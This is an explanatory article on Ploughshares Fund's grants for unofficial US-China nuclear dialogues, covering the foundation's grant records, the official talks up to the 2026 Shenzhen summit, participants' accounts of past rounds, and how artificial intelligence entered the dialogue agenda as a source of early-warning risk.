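# Ploughshares Fund support for US-China nuclear and strategic stability dialogue

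## Ploughshares and the place of unofficial talks between the United States and China

Ploughshares Fund, which now usually goes by Ploughshares, is an American foundation that makes grants to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. It is separate from Project Ploughshares, a Canadian organisation. Some of its grants have paid for meetings where American and Chinese experts discuss nuclear weapons without negotiating for their governments, and for research on why China is enlarging its arsenal.

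Sally Lilienthal, a sculptor and philanthropist, started Ploughshares Fund in San Francisco in 1981. According to the foundation's *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026), she invited the civic leader Lew Butler and the physicist Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel laureate, to her living room to talk about how they might change the world. Chamberlain argued that nuclear weapons, which then numbered more than 56,000, were a far bigger problem than all the others. By its own count, the foundation had 62 donors and made $150,000 in grants in its first year.

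Ploughshares is a public foundation, so it raises money from individuals, families and other foundations instead of relying on one family's endowment. MacArthur Foundation's *Ploughshares Fund* lists an award of $500,000 in 2021 and a two-year award of $148,734 in 2022, the second for a coordinator who helped a small group of nuclear funders plan their grants together. Funders can withdraw this kind of support. MacArthur was the largest funder in the field when it closed its nuclear programme in 2023, according to the timeline in Ploughshares' *Our History*.

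In its early decades Ploughshares also backed campaigns against landmines and chemical weapons, but since 2009 it has worked only on nuclear weapons. Much of its best-known work has been advocacy in Washington for the 2010 New START treaty between the United States and Russia and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The China work is a small part of what it does, but it has supported dialogue between experts from the beginning. In the 1980s it started and funded programmes in which American and Russian scientists worked together on problems such as treaty verification and accidental launch. Ploughshares Fund's *About Us* credits American and Soviet scientists whom the foundation funded with the first demonstration that a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. This is the foundation's account of its own success, but it illustrates the basic case for unofficial talks, which is that private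 experts can sometimes answer a technical question on which governments are stuck. The foundation's timeline also briefly mentions "a similar program in China", but names no participants or results.

### Who attends

Diplomats classify these talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official meetings between governments, where representatives speak for their states and can commit them. Track 2, also written Track II, brings together academics, analysts and former officials without authority to commit their governments. In Track 1.5, serving officials join them in a private capacity, so that a colonel or a diplomat can listen, suggest an idea and report the reaction to their government without the idea becoming policy.

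Outsiders can find it hard to tell Track 2 talks from Track 1.5. In November 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American group, took former senior US officials and its own experts to Beijing. NTI (2026) described the purpose as reducing the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised nuclear use. The American side fits Track 2, but the meeting was Track 1.5 if even one of the "Chinese counterparts" whom the delegation met was a serving official.

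### The arsenals and the vocabulary

The standard public estimates of nuclear arsenals come from researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates the US military stockpile at about 3,700 warheads in February 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 by July. For Russia, Ploughshares uses the same series' figure of 4,400. These totals exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

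China's arsenal is about a sixth the size of the American one, but it is growing much faster. Hui Zhang, a nuclear specialist at Harvard's Belfer Center, pointed out in *What Xi, Trump, and Putin Should Agree on in Shenzhen* (2026) that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range forces, never covered China and expired in February 2026.

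Strategic stability is one of four terms that recur when Americans and Chinese discuss these forces. In the usual American sense, it means that neither side has reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for more weapons. Chinese experts often use it more broadly to describe the whole political relationship. Official language allows both readings. Before the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Beijing announced that they would discuss "promoting strategic stability in major-power relations", in the words Zhang quoted. An American arms controller might think this refers to missiles when a Chinese diplomat could just as well mean Taiwan.

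Two countries are mutually vulnerable when neither can prevent the other from retaliating with nuclear weapons, even by striking first. Their arsenals need not be equal, but each must have enough warheads that would survive a first strike and get past the other's defences. Golden Dome, the missile shield with interceptors in space that the United States is building, therefore affects mutual vulnerability as directly as the number of warheads does.

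China has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. The United States has not made this pledge. Li Chijiang, China's ambassador for disarmament, repeated it at the United Nations on October 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

Launch under attack is a posture in which a country fires its missiles after it detects an incoming attack but before the warheads land. It can leave leaders very little time to decide. In a hypothetical crisis, an American and a Chinese warship have collided, sailors have died and both countries have put their forces on alert. At three in the morning, a Chinese satellite registers what look like missile launches from the American interior. A missile would take roughly half an hour to arrive. Analysts might need five minutes to check the signal,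 and getting the leader and senior commanders on the line might take five more. Sending the order, carrying it out and getting the missiles clear of their silos might take another ten. That would leave about ten minutes to judge whether the signal came from an attack, a faulty sensor or a rocket carrying a satellite.

A leader who planned to wait out the attack and retaliate with whatever weapons survived would not face this deadline. If nothing had exploded by half past three, the leader would know the alarm was false, and nobody would have died because of it. Launch under attack is meant to make striking first less useful to an enemy, since the missiles it targets will have left before its warheads arrive. But it requires a government to act on a warning instead of an explosion, and if the warning is false, that government will have used nuclear weapons first, even if it had pledged not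 to.

### The official record

American and Chinese officials have had few chances to talk such a case through. Their last meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China chose not to follow it up, citing its displeasure at American decisions to transfer arms to Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Governments can close an official channel to protest about something unrelated to the talks, and this is probably the best argument for keeping an unofficial one. Cancelling a Track 2 meeting is a weaker protest because the other government loses less.

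Much of the public information about these contacts comes from *Arms Control Today*, the magazine of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for disarmament. The association has received at least one Ploughshares grant. The magazine's editorials are advocacy, but the grant does not make its journalism Ploughshares' work.

One official forum, the P5 process, did continue. Since 2010 it has brought together the five countries that the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) for occasional consultations. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the five met again in New York in the week of October 5, 2026 (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). None of the five governments publicly described the outcome. Senior officials attend some sessions and technical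 experts attend others, but heads of state never do. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, argued in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the process has produced nothing tangible on arms control. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records that the treaty's 2026 review conference also ended without an agreed document.

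American and Chinese officials began to talk quietly on the sidelines of gatherings like these in 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the talks on September 24. The American side wanted answers to its charge that China had set off a nuclear explosion equivalent to ten tons of TNT in June 2020. That is less than a thousandth of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. According to a Russian summary of the newspaper's report by the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва, in *WSJ*, the two sides had met in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, the Chinese denied any test, and they agreed to another round in October. They were discussing risk reduction and new means of verification, with no arms control agreement in view.

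On October 6, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two governments had talked about letting each other's officials into nuclear facilities. The CNN source cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) said that China first proposed the idea and that it extended to the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), stressed that CNN had called the discussions preliminary and informal, and that Reuters could not confirm them.

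Three days later senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had proposed no such visits. Their denial, as the magazine reported it, did not rule out that the two sides had discussed them. When Trump met Xi in September, he spoke in favour of three-way arms control talks, but the two presidents did not discuss site visits, according to an American official cited by the Russian state agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026).

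China's public position did not change. On October 16, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, because its forces are far smaller than those of the United States or Russia (孟, 2026, *特朗普称美正就无核化问题与中俄磋商，中方回应*). The same day in New York, Li demanded drastic cuts from the state with the largest arsenal.

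Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held their first three-way meeting, which lasted 80 minutes, in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. Their declaration, which Xinhua published as *Full text* (2026), has four points. The first three deal with reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no time frame and announced no arms control talks. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would stay in touch at working level. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

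The sentence about nuclear war was not new. It dates from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and the P5 governments had all endorsed it in January 2022. Kimball considers the 2022 text stronger because the five governments also declared a wish for progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. Xi may have signalled a shift in remarks released before the meeting, which left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission, but it may mean little, since Mao and Li had both insisted on the larger powers' duty to disarm only a month before. Trump's account of the bargaining also suggests that China still wants American cuts. He told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. A cut of that size, which Trump called "a hard thing" to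 do, would still leave the United States with nearly three times China's present stockpile.

The day before the summit, NTI's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) defined success as a commitment by the leaders together with clear directives to begin sustained talks among diplomatic, political and military experts. The leaders made that commitment in Shenzhen. If they also gave directives, they have not published them.

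In Washington on November 20, Trump told reporters that China had agreed for the first time to talks with the United States and Russia on reducing nuclear risk, according to IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026). The three-way format is new, but Chinese officials had discussed nuclear risks with both countries in the P5 process for years. Trump gave no date for the talks. In the December issue of *Arms Control Today*, Kimball wrote that there were still no negotiations with Russia or China.

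## What the grant records show

Since mid-2021, Ploughshares has made at least 13 grants whose stated purposes mention China. Some supported meetings, while others supported research or efforts to change American policy. Amounts have been found for only two of the grants, totaling $110,000.

Ploughshares' website describes the purpose of each grant, but not its date or amount. An older version of the *Our Grantees* page, with entries from about 2023 and 2024, has a sentence or so on each recipient's grant. The page as it stood on 1 December 2026 has the same format but lists mostly new grants. Amounts come from the 2025 annual report and from Form 990, the return that American charities file with the tax authorities each year. Both use a fiscal year that runs from July to June, so fiscal 2025 ended on 30 June 2025.

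Some of the missing grant dates can be inferred by elimination. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, probably received its grant in fiscal 2024. Ploughshares Fund posted a web entry for the centre on 28 July 2024, and the centre is not among the grantees in Ploughshares Fund's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), the fiscal 2023 names in its *Our Grantees*, or the itemised fiscal 2025 grants in its *Steadfast in a Fractured World* (2025). Tong Zhao's grant at the Carnegie Endowment probably dates from fiscal 2024 by the same reasoning, but this is less certain because Carnegie has received several other Ploughshares grants.

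| Type | Recipient | Purpose | Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue | US-China Track 2 dialogue and tabletop exercise | Probably 2024 | Not found |
| Meetings | Foreign Policy for America | US-China working group, as part of a wider advocacy grant | 2023 or 2024 | Not found |
| Meetings | Quincy Institute | Track 2 work towards four-party talks on Korea | 2025 | $65,000 |
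| Meetings | Geneva Graduate Institute | Expert convenings before Track 2 dialogues with Russia and China | 2026 or later | Not found |
| Research | Pacific Forum (David Santoro) | Chinese approaches to arms control | 2022 | Not found |
| Research | University of Pennsylvania (Fiona Cunningham) | Reasons for China's nuclear expansion | 2023 | Not found |
| Research | Carnegie Endowment (Tong Zhao) | Possible Chinese shift to launch under attack, with a Track 2 meeting | Probably 2024 | Not found |
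| Research | Middlebury College (Jeffrey Lewis) | Nuclear and missile activities in North Korea and China | 2025 | $45,000 |
| Research | Middlebury College (Jeffrey Lewis) | Key nuclear sites in Iran, China, North Korea and elsewhere | 2026 or later | Not found |
| Advocacy | Quincy Institute | Restraint and diplomacy towards China, Iran and North Korea | 2023 or 2024 | Not found |
| Advocacy | Friends Committee on National Legislation and its education fund (two grants) | Diplomacy with Iran, North Korea, Russia and China | 2023 or 2024 | Not found |
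| Advocacy | Defense Priorities Foundation | Distribution of a paper on China's nuclear expansion | 2026 or later | Not found |

Charities must itemise grants above $5,000 on Form 990, so the older amounts should be in the returns for those years. Ploughshares' *990 Forms* has the returns for fiscal 2021 to 2024. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue could still be hard to identify, because the form gives the region and purpose of grants abroad but not the recipient's name. For example, Ploughshares Fund's *Form 990 FY2025* (2026) lists a $60,000 grant for a network of women working on peace in the Middle East only as money sent to Europe. The annual report identifies the recipient as the European Council on Foreign Relations.

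### Meetings

The grant to the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue is the clearest case of Ploughshares sponsoring talks between Americans and Chinese about their own countries' nuclear weapons. It supported a Track 2 dialogue and a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through decisions in an invented crisis. According to Ploughshares, both dealt with nuclear stability and reducing nuclear risks. The foundation's standard wording is that a grant is "to support" an activity, which could mean it paid for the whole event or only some of the travel.

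The $65,000 for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint, was instead for promoting the idea of talks among the United States, China and the two Koreas. Quincy's Track 2 work would explore how Washington and Beijing could head off rising tensions and the spread of nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula. The stated purpose does not mention China's own arsenal.

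Ploughshares had supported this kind of work before. Ploughshares Fund's *Investing in Peace and Security Worldwide* (2005) describes the foundation's efforts around the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The foundation had increased its funding of Track 2 projects, including some on the roles of China and Japan, but its account does not identify who ran these or indicate whether Chinese experts took part. The only older example is the "similar program in China" that the foundation dates to the 1980s. Ploughshares has an annual report online for every year from 2005 to 2025, so the 13 recent grants are only a minimum count of its China work.

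It is less clear whether the working group at Foreign Policy for America, a Washington advocacy organisation, included Chinese experts. A "US-China working group" could bring the two sides together, or it could be a group of Americans who discuss policy towards China. Ploughshares' grant to the Geneva Graduate Institute supported "expert convenings and policy coordination" in anticipation of Track 2 dialogues with Russia and China, so it paid towards the preparation. Another sponsor may be paying for the dialogues.

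Carnegie also received $50,000 and $40,000 in fiscal 2025 for policy dialogues on "key issues". These dialogues may well have been for the Middle East, as Carnegie's dialogue grant on the December 2026 list is, so Zhao's earlier grant is not enough reason to assume they involved China.

### Research

Ploughshares' annual Paul Olum grant went to research on China's nuclear policy in 2022 and 2023. The 2022 grant supported David Santoro of Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, who was to study Chinese approaches to arms control and develop a strategy for responding constructively to China's expansion. The 2023 grant went to Fiona Cunningham, a political scientist. Ploughshares Fund's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) describes a year-long project in which she would study Chinese-language sources, conduct interviews in East Asia and write an article for a peer-reviewed journal. The Vivian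 and Paul Olum Foundation gave Ploughshares between $25,000 and $99,999 in each of those fiscal years, which may indicate the size of the grant, although neither annual report links these gifts to it.

Zhao's grant covered his study of whether China might adopt launch under attack, as well as a related Track 2 meeting and briefings for policymakers. Even if a total for this grant were found, it would not show how much went to the meeting.

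Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear and missile programmes at Middlebury College's James Martin Center, is the only China researcher on both versions of the website list. His $45,000 in funding for fiscal 2025 also covered work on North Korea and media outreach.

Ploughshares also supports two of the main public sources on US-China nuclear issues, although neither grant mentions China. The Federation of American Scientists, which publishes the standard warhead estimates, received $90,000 in fiscal 2025 for its analysis of the world's nuclear weapons and its media work. The Arms Control Association, whose magazine reports on the official talks, received $178,000 for research, advocacy and a network of physicists.

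### Policy advocacy

The Friends Committee on National Legislation is a Quaker group that lobbies Congress. On the older list, it and its education fund had grants to promote diplomacy with Iran, North Korea, Russia and China. By fiscal 2025, the descriptions of their grants, $110,000 and $20,000, mentioned only "relevant states". Foreign Policy for America received $125,000 that year for a "diplomacy-first" foreign policy, and the description no longer mentioned the US-China working group. The work on China may have stopped, or Ploughshares may just have shortened the description.

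Defense Priorities is another Washington think tank that favours restraint. Its grant was for circulating a paper on China's nuclear expansion and taking it to policymakers, so it belongs under advocacy. Nothing in the entry indicates that Ploughshares paid for the research behind the paper.

In November 2021 the Ploughshares Fund board approved $1.27 million for 19 organisations, an average of about $67,000 each. In a press release, the foundation said the grants aimed, among other things, to "counter anti-China alarmism driving nuclear spending". It did not say which organisations would do this. Quincy was one of the 19, but the release mentions it only in connection with Iran. Spending on China would therefore be only part of the $1.27 million.

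### What an entry can prove

The December 2026 list no longer includes the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, Zhao's research, the US-China working group or Cunningham's project. Ploughshares does not give reasons on its website. Each grant runs for a period fixed in advance, and Cunningham's was for one year. An entry can disappear because the work is finished, the grantee did not apply again, another funder took over or Ploughshares turned down a renewal. The missing entries therefore do not show that Ploughshares had lost interest in the work or was unhappy with the results.

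The website's list is also incomplete. Both versions omit Quincy's $65,000 grant, the only one with both an amount and a stated US-China Track 2 purpose. Anyone who relied on the website would have concluded that Ploughshares had no such project in fiscal 2025.

The foundation's files probably contain better evidence. According to Ploughshares Fund, each grantee signs an agreement that sets out the project, the amount, the duration and what it must produce. At the end, the grantee submits a report with financial statements showing how it spent the money, and it must return anything left over. It cannot receive another grant until programme staff have accepted the report. A second grant to the same organisation therefore suggests that staff accepted its first report. That acceptance is a check on spending and delivery, not evidence that a dialogue changed anyone's mind in Beijing or Washington.

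No grant purpose mentions artificial intelligence, either in the two versions of the list or in the fiscal 2025 annual report and tax return. The annual report does mention it in an article on Women Transforming Global Security, a network that Ploughshares launched in September 2025 with two partner organisations. The network's organisers considered "strengthening norms around AI and nuclear risk" an area where working together could have an immediate effect. This was a plan for the foundation's own network, with no stated connection to China. Experts at a funded meeting could still have discussed AI at length, since a one-sentence grant purpose does not list everything on a meeting's agenda.

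### The budget and the cost of a dialogue

Ploughshares made $4,622,000 in grants in fiscal 2022, which it described as its largest investment in grants since 2015. Grants totalled $4,524,475 in fiscal 2023 and $4,076,302 in fiscal 2024, then fell by almost a third to $2,819,923 in fiscal 2025. These figures exclude about $300,000 a year from the Cowles Fund, which the foundation reports separately. The two fiscal 2025 grants that name China made up just under 4 per cent of that year's total, and both also dealt with Korea.

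A Pentagon agency spent roughly $5 million over 15 years on one series of nuclear dialogues with China, or about $333,000 a year. That annual amount would have been 7 per cent of Ploughshares' grants in fiscal 2023 and 12 per cent in fiscal 2025. The foundation could have afforded it only by giving one project far more than it normally does. The largest grant in its fiscal 2025 annual report was $190,000, for women's peace organisations in South Asia and the Middle East, which would have funded the Pentagon series for about seven months. Quincy's $65,000 would have funded it for a little over two. The comparison is rough because the Pentagon figure is an average over many years of lower prices and doesn't account for how many people attended or how far they travelled. Even so, it suggests that a typical Ploughshares grant can pay for a meeting, a share of one or the preparation for one, and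 that a long-running series would need other funders.

Other funders have also supported this field. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, worked with the US National Academy of Sciences on a forum that co-ordinates unofficial dialogues among the United States, Russia and China. This led to a $429,000 grant in 2024, more than six times the size of Quincy's. Founders Pledge described the American side of this work as fragmented, with some projects duplicating each other and some topics not covered. The "policy coordination" in the Geneva grant may be meant to address the same problem.

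Pacific Forum, Santoro's institute, also has more than one funder. In December 2024 Carnegie Corporation, a New York foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, made a two-year grant to support Pacific Forum's general work. Carnegie Corporation's *Pacific Forum International* (2024) lists research support for US-China Track 2 dialogues on nuclear topics among the planned activities. The fact that Ploughshares once paid for Santoro's research therefore does not show that it funded any particular dialogue involving Pacific Forum.

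Ploughshares is less able to expand its China work than it was in 2023. In fiscal 2025 it spent $7.5 million against income of $5.1 million, and covered the gap from reserves. Contributions were $3.1 million, down from $8.8 million in fiscal 2023, although the earlier figure included several multi-year pledges. The foundation has also been spending more of its money on bringing nuclear organisations together. This and its other programme work cost $2.6 million in fiscal 2025, nearly as much as its grants. The coalitions it listed that year included one on Iran and one on North Korea, but none on China.

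### Advocacy and neutrality

Ploughshares openly seeks to eliminate nuclear weapons. In the 2021 press release, its president, Emma Belcher, called for diplomacy, "not a new great power competition or new cold war". An American official who thinks alarm about China is justified might reasonably wonder whether a dialogue sponsored by Ploughshares would invite people who disagree with the fund. The published grant records include no argument about this from Ploughshares, its critics or Chinese participants, so any assessment has to rest on how the grants work.

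The worry is greatest when the same organisation convenes discussions and lobbies. Foreign Policy for America is a 501(c)(4) organisation under US tax law, so it can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. One grant funded both its US-China working group and its advocacy for diplomacy. A group like that has a position to defend before the first meeting, and would find it awkward to conclude that talks were making no progress.

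A meeting can be fair even if its funder is not neutral. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue works as a mediator and would lose its usefulness if either side thought it was partisan. Other possible sponsors also have interests. The Pentagon is a party to the rivalry, and some Chinese experts might be more wary of its money than of a peace foundation's. Ploughshares has also criticised Beijing, writing in its 2022 annual report that China appeared to be expanding its nuclear capabilities while "sidestepping the invitation from the US to talk bilaterally".

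Ploughshares favors talks between the two countries, as expected of a sponsor of dialogue. Its views on American nuclear spending matter more, because they could affect who is invited and which conclusions reach Congress. An independent convener that chose its own participants and published its own account would be a good safeguard. The published grant purposes do not show who chose the participants for any of these meetings.

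## What participants reported, and how artificial intelligence came onto the agenda

The fullest record of how Americans and Chinese talk about nuclear weapons comes from a Track 1.5 series that ran from 2004 to 2019. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that works on weapons of mass destruction, provided almost all the money. Ploughshares did not fund the series. Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other, and official nuclear talks had repeatedly failed to start.

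In *Taking Stock*, a volume of essays by American and Chinese participants, Roberts (2020) reports 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Pacific Forum organised most of the series on the American side. Its main Chinese partners were two institutes, one with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the other to the foreign ministry.

### Agreeing on words

Much of the early effort went into vocabulary. Santoro and Gromoll (2020), in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, recall that Chinese participants objected to the word "deterrence", which to them suggested blackmail, and looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. They were also suspicious of "strategic stability", because it might mean freezing the balance of power before China had finished rising. The participants took four to five years to reach a common understanding of such basics. A single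 meeting between strangers, about what a typical Ploughshares grant could buy, might never get past this stage.

The officers who operate China's nuclear missiles did not attend at first. From 2009 they came, but sat against the back wall and rarely spoke. Later they moved to the conference table and presented papers, and serving officers joined the retired ones. By then the Chinese delegates had also begun to disagree with each other in front of the Americans. In 2008 the Americans learned of a high-level review in Beijing of whether to keep the no-first-use pledge, drop it or add conditions to it. Party leaders kept the pledge and decided to improve the quality of China's forces before greatly increasing their number.

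Some Chinese participants doubted that the pledge would hold if American conventional weapons were destroying China's nuclear forces. Others asked whether it applied to Taiwan, since Beijing regards the island as part of China. Senior members of the American delegation called mutual vulnerability with China an "objective fact", but explained that no president could say so to Congress or to allies such as Japan.

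### Exercises and a mistake about satellites

The Chinese side initially vetoed escalation as a topic, so the two delegations ran tabletop exercises about invented countries, or about India and Pakistan. Santoro and Gromoll found that people spoke more freely in small groups with roles to play. The exercises had limits. In one about the collapse of North Korea, the Americans asked what China would do at a critical point, and the Chinese players asked what the United States would recommend. The Chinese players later confided that they had to be careful because Pyongyang might find out that China was discussing the subject.

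The most valuable exchange may have been about satellites. Chinese participants reasoned that American forces depend so heavily on satellites that destroying them quickly would make Washington back down. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could justify a nuclear response. The Chinese seemed incredulous. In a real crisis, a Chinese commander who expected Washington to back down could have started a nuclear war by attacking satellites to end a conventional war. Santoro and Gromoll do not report whether the Americans' warning reached anyone who writes China's war plans.

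### Why the American side stopped

The US government had always wanted the series to lead to official talks. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants wanted them too, and Roberts describes their advice to accept the American invitation as apparently unanimous, but the Communist Party leadership refused. Chinese delegates then began to argue that the unofficial talks worked so well that official ones were unnecessary, a conclusion their American sponsors did not want.

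The Chinese hosts did not hold the Beijing round due in 2018. No missile officers came to Hawaii in 2019, and the next Beijing round did not take place either. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency ended its support after concluding that the meetings were producing fewer new insights and that the United States had to carry out its threat to stop. It also wanted the money for dialogues with allies.

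Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who wrote the main Chinese assessment in *Taking Stock*, gives different reasons for the decline. She writes that China postponed the 2018 round because of American sanctions on the PLA's armaments department and its head, that visas became harder to get, and that several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports. Both accounts are plausible, and both attribute much of the decline to the wider US-China relationship.

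### Who learned more

The usual American complaint is that China took more from the meetings than it gave. Santoro and Gromoll concede that discussion of missile defence was more of an American monologue than a dialogue, with the Chinese asking for technical detail and deflecting questions about their own programme. One Chinese participant compared requests for transparency to a guest asking to see the bedroom and then looking in the closets.

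David Santoro and Robert Gromoll reply that most of what the Americans disclosed was already public, whereas China published very little, so the smaller amount the Americans learned in return was worth more. They call the series a "win-win". Their argument is reasonable, but Santoro helped organise the dialogue, Gromoll attended many rounds, and the agency that paid for the meetings also paid for their review. Santoro repeated the verdict in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), with funding from Carnegie Corporation. He argued that sponsors needed to know that neither country gained more if they were to revive the talks, which gives an organiser a reason to reach this conclusion. He was franker about results, and thought it impossible to say whether the dialogues had brought official talks closer or had been "talk shops".

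Roberts, who was briefly a co-organiser, also judged the series a success, but he recorded a failure on the American side. American officials kept assuring China that they did not intend their homeland missile defences to stop the large-scale attacks China could launch. Chinese experts explained that this missed the point, because China planned to retaliate with the few missiles left after an American first strike, and a limited defence might stop those. The American participants understood the argument, but their government did not change its assurances.

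Chinese participants also gave mixed signals about China's build-up. They insisted that Beijing would not seek parity, an assurance that has held up less well than their warning that American missile defences and conventional weapons might force China to expand and that, unlike the Soviet Union, it could afford an arms race.

### Shanghai, March 2024

The nuclear dialogue resumed in person in March 2024, when about half a dozen Americans met Chinese scholars and former PLA officers for two days in a Shanghai hotel. Santoro, who organised the American side, told Reuters that the Chinese delegates said they were "absolutely convinced" that China could win a conventional war over Taiwan without nuclear weapons. Dawn published the Reuters report as *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024). Santoro described the delegates' position on China's arsenal as "business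 as usual, you guys are exaggerating". Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another delegate, confirmed his description and added that Chinese talking points centred on whether their weapons would survive a first strike.

Thomas's *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks* presents a translated account by Liu Chong, a Chinese participant who works at an international relations institute in Beijing. After the talks, Liu thought that earlier points of agreement were weakening, and his main example was mutual vulnerability. In earlier rounds, American scholars had said that their country could accept it, though no president would say so publicly. In Shanghai, a well-known American whom Liu does not name said the United States could accept retaliation by a few Chinese warheads but not by dozens or hundreds, which would be an "existential threat".

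The Chinese scholars heard this as an American wish to keep the option of striking first. Liu argued that a larger Chinese force would increase stability because it would make an American first strike less tempting without making a Chinese one more likely. An American could answer that a force of hundreds of warheads also gives China options that a small force does not, such as using a few and holding the rest in reserve.

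The two accounts do not contradict each other, since the Americans remembered Chinese assurances that nothing had changed and Liu remembered an American change of position. The assurances also need careful reading. The delegates told Santoro that China did not want nuclear parity, which an American would take as a promise about the number of weapons, but Roberts notes that the PLA's official dictionary defines parity as mutual vulnerability, whatever the numbers. By July 2025, Chinese participants in another dialogue were telling Americans that China's existing arsenal was too small even for minimum deterrence, which means having just enough weapons to deter a first strike.

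### The meetings that Ploughshares funded

Much less is known about the two clearest cases of Ploughshares support for meetings on China's own nuclear forces: the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's Track 2 dialogue and exercise, and the Track 2 meeting connected to Tong Zhao's research. Ploughshares gives their purposes but not their dates, places, participants or results, though the organisers may have published more. Confidentiality is normal in this work. Santoro's report on the Shanghai round, for example, went to the US government and not to the public.

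Neither account of the Shanghai round mentions the centre or Ploughshares, or says who paid, so they don't show that it was the centre's dialogue, although the centre's grant probably dates from the same fiscal year. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the Shanghai round was the only semi-official meeting since the pandemic to deal with nuclear weapons in detail. If that is right, the centre's dialogue probably took place later, unless it was so discreet that Reuters's sources did not know of it.

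### When AI arrived

Artificial intelligence was at most a minor subject in the series that ended in 2019. Yao lists it among the emerging technologies that participants discussed. Li Bin, a professor at Tsinghua University and another contributor to *Taking Stock*, recalled that the new technologies other than missile defence had received "little or no attention". Both accounts could be right if AI came up only in passing. Space and cyber weapons got more time, but Roberts found few Americans who had thought about even those in relation to China.

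Experts from both countries reviewed the series online in September 2020. The Chinese experts suggested more work on how new technologies affect stability, and Lewis Dunn, one of the Americans, included AI in a proposed agenda for future talks. Liu reported that participants in the Shanghai round disagreed significantly about how AI, hypersonic weapons, space and cyber would affect stability among the major powers, but he did not explain the disagreements. The participants generally agreed that these technologies could speed up escalation and make a crisis harder to manage.

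In 2025 AI began to appear in the organisers' summaries. NTI, the Grandview Institution in Beijing and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network had started a dialogue in October 2024 on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government searches its own nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* lists AI, cyber and space systems as possible sources of such weaknesses. Such a review needs no treaty or inspections, and a government can keep the results secret. China can therefore accept it more easily than most American proposals, but outsiders cannot tell whether a government has fixed the weaknesses it found.

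The third round took place in Beijing on November 9 and 10, 2026. Participants compared views on how AI might create new nuclear risks and how fail-safe practices could adapt, according to NTI. One of the American delegates, Rebecca Hersman, came from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

Grandview also held a dialogue with Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation, in December 2025. The agenda included the impact of AI on nuclear security, according to the China-United States Exchange Foundation in Hong Kong (CUSEF, 2025). The American participants included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Ellis, a former commander of US nuclear forces. The Chinese participants included Sun Xiangli of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

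### What the worry is

The published summaries list AI as a risk but give little detail on how it would cause harm. The first worry is early warning. Software can sort satellite and radar signals faster than people can, but real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system's alarms will mostly be false. A system that examines 10,000 suspicious events a year and wrongly classifies one in 10,000 as an attack will raise about one false alarm a year, and there has never been a real nuclear missile attack. Developers therefore have to train the system on simulations. Officers who have watched it work correctly for months may trust it when it is wrong.

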